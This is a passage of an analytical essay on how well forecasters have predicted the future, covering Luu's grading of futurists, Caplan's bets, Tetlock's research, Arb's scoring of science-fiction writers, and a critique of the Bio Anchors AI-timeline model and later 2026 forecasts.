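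The Microsoft documents are internal memos that became public through the legal case against the company. The best known are *Road Kill on the Information Highway* (1993) by Nathan Myhrvold, who ran Microsoft's research, and *The Internet Tidal Wave* (1995) by Bill Gates. Their predictions have no dates, so Luu doesn't score them. He says he would rate them about as accurate as Yegge in their general vision, and he finds them more impressive because their predictions were more ambitious. Microsoft's executives saw that the browser could become a platform on which other companies build their programs, and that it would then matter more than any operating system, including Windows. They also saw how this could happen despite Microsoft's efforts to stop it, as it later did.

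Luu concludes from these cases that good predictors know their field deeply and take their own mistakes seriously. Yegge, for example, thought readers who discussed Luu's review had scored his predictions too generously. Microsoft's executives blamed themselves for not foreseeing that two big products, OS/2 and LanMan, would fail because they didn't work with older software.

### Caplan's bets since 2022

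Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doesn't fit this account, because he bets on many subjects outside his field. When Luu wrote, Caplan reported that he had won 23 bets out of 23. He wins by finding people who expect something dramatic and betting that it won't happen.

Some of these bets were very safe. *My Complete Bet Inventory* records that in 2007 Caplan put up $200 against $1 that Ron Paul wouldn't be the next US president. Only someone more than 99.5% sure should take that bet, yet winning it adds as much to a tally of wins as winning a bet at even odds. Other bets were closer to real forecasts. The inventory at Econlib (2016) includes a $100 bet he won that US inflation wouldn't reach 10% in any 12 months before 2016. His luckiest win was a 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, since the United Kingdom left on January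 31 of that year.

Luu expected Caplan to lose one bet, on global warming, and he will. In 2014 Caplan bet $333 against fellow economist Yoram Bauman's $1,000 that the years 2015–2029 would be at most 0.05°C warmer on average than 2000–2014. He wins if the 2015–2029 average is no more than 0.68°C above the 20th-century average. *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet with Bryan Caplan* (Bauman, 2026) gives a figure of 1.01°C for the first 11 years. For Caplan to win, the last four years would have to be about 0.2°C colder than the 20th-century average.

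Caplan's bet on AI is a better test of his method, because he made it using the same reasoning that had worked before. In late 2022 the chatbot ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam in labor economics. Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95% of new technologies are greatly oversold, and that enthusiasm for AI looked to him like "mass hysteria". Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI, bet him $500 that by January 30, 2029, an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. Caplan will give the AI the exams and grade them like a student's.

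Three months later, a reader gave the same exam to GPT-4, a newer model from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, and Caplan graded the answers (*GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*). GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100, where 60 is an A, and would have come fourth in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me", he wrote. He suspected at first that his own blog post about the exam had got into the model's training data, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A (Caplan 2023, *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*). He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. AI models have improved a lot since then, so he will almost certainly lose.

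Betting against big change is still a good way to win bets. If Caplan loses both of these, he will have won 23 out of 25, far better than anyone else here. But his method by design misses the few big changes that do happen, and those matter most to someone who wants to know what the world will look like in 20 years. Luu made this point before the AI bet existed, writing that the method would never predict a big change until it was already very likely. One reader of *AI Bet!* said more bluntly that if you always predict "no", you will be right over 95% of the time and miss every technology that transforms the world.

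Caplan hasn't changed his approach much. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he bets $5,000 against $1,000 that the world economy won't reach four times its 2024 size, or shrink to half of it, in any year through 2044. Those odds only make sense if he is more than 83% sure he will win. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7% a year, roughly double the usual rate, so he could still win if AI caused a large boom, but not an extreme one.

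He also has a bet from 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid in advance and gets back more if people are still walking the Earth on January 1, 2030. This is a neat way to bet on the end of the world, but it shouldn't count toward anyone's track record, because nobody would be alive to record the result if Caplan lost.

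### Tetlock on experts and long horizons

Philip Tetlock had much better data than Luu. He studied expert predictions for almost 20 years before *Superforecasting*. Collins writes in *Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock gave experts three possible outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or getting stronger, and asked them to divide ten points among the three according to how likely each was. This let him check their calibration as well as their accuracy.

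Luu and Tetlock both found that people who explain everything with one big idea predict poorly, and that those who work from specific facts and adjust their tools to the question do better. They disagree about how much expertise matters. Tetlock's best forecasters were mostly answering questions outside their own fields, and they made up for it by digging into the data. Luu's best predictors, apart from Caplan, had spent years in the industry they wrote about. Luu regards these as two versions of the same habit. That is a fair enough description, but the two versions lead to different advice, because a careful outsider can learn to work like Tetlock's forecasters in a few weeks, while learning to predict like Gates takes a career.

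They also disagree about how far ahead anyone can see. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock reports that expert accuracy fell toward chance about five years out, and he sees no evidence that anyone can forecast more than the obvious about politics or economics ten years ahead. Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and some of what Microsoft's executives foresaw took longer than that. Luu suggests that they may have done better because of their expertise, or because their questions were easier. Tetlock says nobody could have predicted the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010, because it started with a string of coincidences. Guessing in 1980 that computers would keep getting smaller and faster didn't require predicting coincidences like those.

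Later work by Tetlock suggests that both explanations are partly right. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, up to 25 years ahead, about things that rarely change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. A likely reason is that a bomb program takes years of work that specialists can follow, while borders often move when a state suddenly collapses. Computer chips and phone networks are more like bomb programs, so it makes sense that insiders could see some way ahead.

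### Insiders who were wrong

Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive when the iPhone came out in 2007, said there was "no chance" that it would get any significant market share. Luu cites this example and says that Ballmer and his colleagues had information as good as that of Microsoft's leaders ten years earlier, but that many of their predictions were no better than the futurists'.

The Microsoft memos had seemed remarkably farsighted to Luu until he joined Google in 2013 and found that many trends looked obvious from there. Google's data should have made it clear by 2010 that most successful applications would be designed for phones first, yet he saw startups still building for the desktop web in 2016 and 2017. In 2012, quite a few people at Google wanted to bet heavily on deep learning, the technique behind most of today's AI. A competitor with the same information missed it for years.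 So private data helps a great deal, but people who have it still make mistakes, and outsiders can't get it.

Luu picked his good predictors from memory, which weakens his finding that deep knowledge helps prediction. To find out how much it helps, he would have needed something like every forecast that senior people at Microsoft, Novell and IBM wrote in the 1990s. Luu himself says that most of Microsoft's old competitors had ineffective leaders, and those leaders also knew the computer industry well.

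It can also be hard to tell which field a forecaster needs to know. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thought people were overstating what AI could do, bet against it being able to write a mathematics paper good enough for a prestigious journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. Litt could judge the papers better than almost anyone, but he also had to guess how fast AI would improve, and knowing mathematics doesn't help much with that.

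## From futurists to AI timelines: Karnofsky and Bio Anchors

Luu graded old futurists to learn how far to trust new forecasts, and the forecaster he examines most closely is Holden Karnofsky. In June 2022, three months before Luu's essay, Karnofsky took up the economist Tyler Cowen's question of how well past thinkers predicted the future, if you don't just select the ones who got famous by being right. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can say anything useful about events so far off.

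Karnofsky answers that past futurists did "fine" and were mostly guessing off the cuff, while people who forecast AI today survey hundreds of researchers, spend thousands of hours on their reports and practice stating probabilities. Today's forecasts should therefore be better, but he thinks his case holds even if they are only as good. They might turn out like Isaac Asimov's predictions, about half right on hard questions, or like Robert Heinlein's, which Karnofsky considers "basically crap". He thinks this uncertainty is reason enough to take them seriously.

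Karnofsky draws a similar lesson from *The Year 2000*, a well-known book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A later review judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser thought Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident, since they wrote as if they were at least 90% sure. Karnofsky agrees, but says that overconfident people can still make interesting predictions that have a reasonable chance of coming true.

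### Arb's count

Most of Karnofsky's evidence about past futurists comes from a study he commissioned from Arb Research, a small research firm. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for getting it right, so he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction: Asimov, Heinlein and Arthur C. Clarke. Arb excluded their fiction. In about eight weeks, it collected 475 files, roughly a third of their nonfiction, and scored each prediction about technology as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

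Karnofsky leaves the ambiguous and near-miss group out of his percentages, which Luu objects to. Counting the whole group as wrong gives the last column here, for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, by Karnofsky's count | Right, if the middle group is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
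| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Luu would count near misses as wrong and drop the truly ambiguous predictions. Arb merged the two kinds, so scores under Luu's rule would fall somewhere between the last two columns, with the last column as a lower bound. The gap between those columns is larger in some of the smaller categories that make Asimov look good. Karnofsky gives Asimov 73% on purely technological predictions, which is 11 out of 15. Eight more were ambiguous or near misses, and counting them all as wrong lowers the score to 11 out of 23, or 48%.

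Luu also thinks Arb shouldn't have marked some of the predictions right. One is a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sports, which no outcome could have made false. Another is that something "may well" happen. A third, that the consequences of pollution will become more apparent with time, only continues a trend. Removing items like these would lower the scores further, but Luu doesn't say how many there are.

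Readers who commented on Karnofsky's post at LessWrong also found errors. Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent. A reader pointed out that autopilots don't amount to this, and Arb's data collector changed the score to ambiguous and offered a $10 bounty. The reader thought it should be a miss. He also thought Arb had been too hard on Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come much sooner than in 50 years. The collector kept that score, reasoning that Heinlein meant space travel for ordinary people because the passage is about a frail aunt who has retired to the Moon. But the collector agreed that most entries are nothing like the clearly worded questions forecasters use now.

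A small later trial suggests how much the scores depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model extract the predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles and score them on Arb's scale. The model and Arb gave the same score to seven of the ten predictions that Spicer could match between the two sets, and the model generally graded the others more harshly.

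Luu concedes that even under stricter scoring these writers do significantly better than his futurists. Heinlein scores 28%, nearly three times Dixon's 10%. But Luu adds that these scores can't be compared with those of precise forecasts, because vague predictions are easier to get right. He faults Karnofsky for using these scores to defend forecasts that give dates and probabilities.

The lower percentages don't do much damage to Karnofsky's argument, though, since he only needs futurists to be right often enough to be worth hearing. Even a 30% or 10% chance of AI transforming the world this century would be enough to take seriously. But he does need AI forecasts to resemble the predictions Arb scored, and one LessWrong commenter doubted that they do, because an AI that takes over scientific research is a much wilder idea than anything on Asimov's list. Arb did rate how far each prediction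 departed from the conventional wisdom of its time. On the hard ones, with near misses counted as wrong, Clarke got 14 out of 28, Asimov 10 out of 28 and Heinlein 1 out of 18. With that much variation, the average record of futurists is a poor guide to any particular forecast, and it matters more who made the forecast and how.

Karnofsky answers that today's forecasters work much harder. John Wentworth, another commenter, guessed that this makes their forecasts somewhat worse than the science fiction writers', because people who write long institutional reports are partly trying to look respectable. Luu thinks effort helps only if it goes into understanding the data, and that Karnofsky and his colleagues use the futurists' methods and add probabilities at the end. He also accuses Karnofsky of rounding up when he reads the scores for Kurzweil and the Big Three and when he summarizes a report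 on AI and economic growth. Luu bases the accusation about the summary on nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, who told him that it leaves out a major concern in the report. Luu's most detailed criticism, which also draws on nostalgebraist, is of the forecast that Karnofsky found most informative.

### How Bio Anchors works

That forecast is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 as a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander points out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Open Philanthropy probably had most of the money in AI safety, so its view of AI timelines mattered a great deal. Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

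Cotra began by estimating how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Training works by trial and error, so the total depends on the size of the model and on how much computation each try takes. *Forecasting transformative AI* explains that Cotra assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. The length of a try was harder to settle. A person can tell a cat from a dog in a second, but writing a scientific paper takes months, and a million tries at that would take vastly more computation. On the other hand, an AI that can write a good next sentence might be able to write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly. Cotra therefore combined several different estimates, which she called anchors. The most extreme is the amount of computation that all animals have done during evolution.

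She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year:

affordable computation = spending × FLOPS per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

FLOPS per dollar is how much computation a dollar buys, and it rises as chips improve. Algorithmic efficiency is how much AI researchers can get out of the same amount of computation. Transformative AI becomes likely once developers can afford the computation needed to train it. In 2021 a large training run for such a system would have cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world, but Cotra expected the cost to fall and AI budgets to grow to a trillion dollars or more. Because the anchors differ so widely, the forecast is a probability for each year. Karnofsky puts the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

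### Luu's criticism and his mistake

Luu argues that all this machinery comes down to a few simple inputs, and above all to FLOPS per dollar. Nostalgebraist had tried different values, and the chance of transformative AI by 2100 changed like this:

| Further improvement in FLOPS per dollar | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 900 times | 52% |
| About 90,000 times | 66% |
| About 9 million times | 78% |
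| Unlimited | 88% |

Luu thinks the low end of the range, 34%, is too high if computers never improve again, and the high end, 88%, is too low if computation is unlimited and free. Cotra expected FLOPS per dollar to improve by about six more orders of magnitude and considered four conservative. Luu's main complaint is that there was no good reason to expect either, and that the person who chose these inputs was not a deep expert in chips or computer design. If someone just said that transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, he would find that plausible but put no particular faith in it. He trusts the same 80% less when it comes from a model with a guessed input, because the model makes the guess harder to see.

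Luu is right that the model hides uncertainty. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had made the same point about the draft. It said that Cotra entered single numbers for her forecasts of hardware, algorithms and spending, so the result doesn't reflect her doubts about them, and that including those doubts would make the range of dates much wider. But the particular guess that Luu attacks matters less than he suggests. Going by the table, the results for four and six factors of ten differ by about 13 percentage points.

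Luu made a more damaging argument in the first version of his essay. He wrote that the 34% was for a 144-fold improvement in computers, and that only another sixfold improvement raised it to 52%. The next 10,000-fold improvement added only 26 points. No sensible model would behave like this, and Luu said that Cotra's produced nonsense.

A LessWrong commenter, who disclosed being married to Cotra, noticed that Luu had misread nostalgebraist. The 34% is for no improvement, so reaching 52% takes a nearly 900-fold improvement. Each further tenfold improvement adds six or seven points throughout the table, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude. Another reader passed the comment on to Luu, who removed the argument. He called the error "fairly major" but said his conclusion still held, because he had picked the example from a large number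 of mistakes and could have used another. But the corrected essay still calls the model "nonsense" without the argument that supported that claim. The remaining argument is a good objection to the model's false precision, which is a lesser fault.

The commenter went on to defend the model, arguing that Cotra's figure wasn't arbitrary because physics limits how good chips can get and ordinary extrapolation gives some idea of the minimum. Even an error by a factor of ten million would barely change the forecast for the next 10 or 20 years, the period that matters most for decisions. The commenter thought the uncertainty about how much training an AI needs was far larger, and that a better way to challenge the model would be to look at existing AI systems and judge directly how close they seem. The defence is convincing about the next 20 years, but less so about the 80% for 2100, which Luu had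 been attacking.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an earlier reply to skeptics in general, Karnofsky agrees with most of their complaints. Bio Anchors treats computation as the only real obstacle and assumes developers will use brute-force training, and he expects both assumptions to be wrong. He still finds it useful for ruling out extreme views. By 2060, developers should be able to afford nearly any training run anyone has imagined needing, so he would have trouble understanding someone who put the chance of transformative AI by then below 25%. For 2036, he has little sympathy with anyone who says less than 10% or more than 50%.

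Using the model to set a bound is more modest, and it partly avoids Luu's objection, since a bound can hold despite a fair amount of error in the inputs. But the bound is still unreliable if the inputs are wildly wrong, as one of them was.

### How the forecast turned out

In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared Cotra's inputs with what had happened since. Her forecasts of spending and FLOPS per dollar were close, but algorithmic efficiency had improved by about 200% a year, and she had expected about 30%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, effective computation, the product of all three inputs, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. Over five years, that compounds to 140,000-fold growth instead of 600-fold.

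The forecast therefore looks too late. An analyst who put the measured growth rates into an updated version of Cotra's model got a date of 2030 for human-level AI.

Luu was suspicious of the wrong input. The number he said came from thin air has held up well, though the person who came up with it wasn't a chip specialist. Luu also thought 34% was too high for a world in which chips never improve, but it now looks too low because algorithms have improved so fast.

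Luu's broader complaint is stronger, because a few guesses controlled the result and one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress, was badly off. Cotra acknowledged that she had done "very little research" on it and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She deliberately assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on a narrow benchmark would overstate progress toward transformative AI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. The many hours of work on the model didn't prevent this error, which counts against Karnofsky's claim that effort makes today's forecasts more reliable.

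The missing uncertainty mattered too. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, warned in 2022 that the model was overconfident because important inputs were single values, which is the reason Luu gives too. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

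The charge of rounding up doesn't fit here. Kurzweil rounded toward the exciting conclusion, but Cotra adjusted her figure toward a later date, which made it less accurate. Karnofsky's bounds also erred toward later dates. His lower limit of 10% for 2036 looks sound, but many well-informed people now think the chance is above 50%, a view he had no sympathy for.

Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but "spiritually correct" that a complicated model can depend on one or two rough guesses. Nostalgebraist had also briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as another weak input. Alexander still admires the report, because correcting one number would have made it remarkably accurate.

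*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) is more critical, arguing that multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, but fails when one has no connection to reality. Its example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation comes from nematodes, a kind of tiny worm. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the answer. The post compares this to an economist who averages in the Second Coming at one end and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. The comparison is fair, but the anchors don't explain why the forecast date was too late, since changing the growth rates alone corrects it.

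Nobody can conclusively grade Bio Anchors yet, because transformative AI hasn't arrived by Cotra's definition. A forecast that gives an event a small chance also isn't refuted if the event happens. The corrected model's 2030 date matches what many people now expect, but they could be wrong too.

### Forecasts made in 2026

Luu said he would examine current forecasters in a future post, but he doesn't seem to have published one. Readers can apply his tests to those forecasters fairly easily themselves.

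The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its dates much closer in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They do well on several of Luu's tests, since they know the subject in detail, give dates and probabilities, and publish their changes of mind. They also changed their dates before the old ones came due, whereas Kurzweil postponed his date for life expectancy as the old one failed.

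They do worse on the test that Bio Anchors failed. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, so a lot depends on one number again. This number at least describes something happening now, and doesn't require guessing a growth rate decades ahead. But they also have to assume that the speed-up will continue, and Luu's futurists most often went wrong on exponential trends.

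The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The institute asked its panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That is an easier milestone than beating top experts at virtually everything, yet the panel puts it about 20 years later. Unlike most futurists, superforecasters have a good record on questions whose outcomes are known. But they earned it on short-range questions, and these dates are more than 20 years away. The panel also answered in April and May, and AI has improved a lot since then.

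Luu's tests don't clearly favor either the AI Futures Project or the superforecasters. The project has the deep knowledge he found in Yegge and Gates, and the superforecasters have the calibration Tetlock measured. The project's prediction about AI researchers will at least be easy to check when 2027 ends in 13 months.
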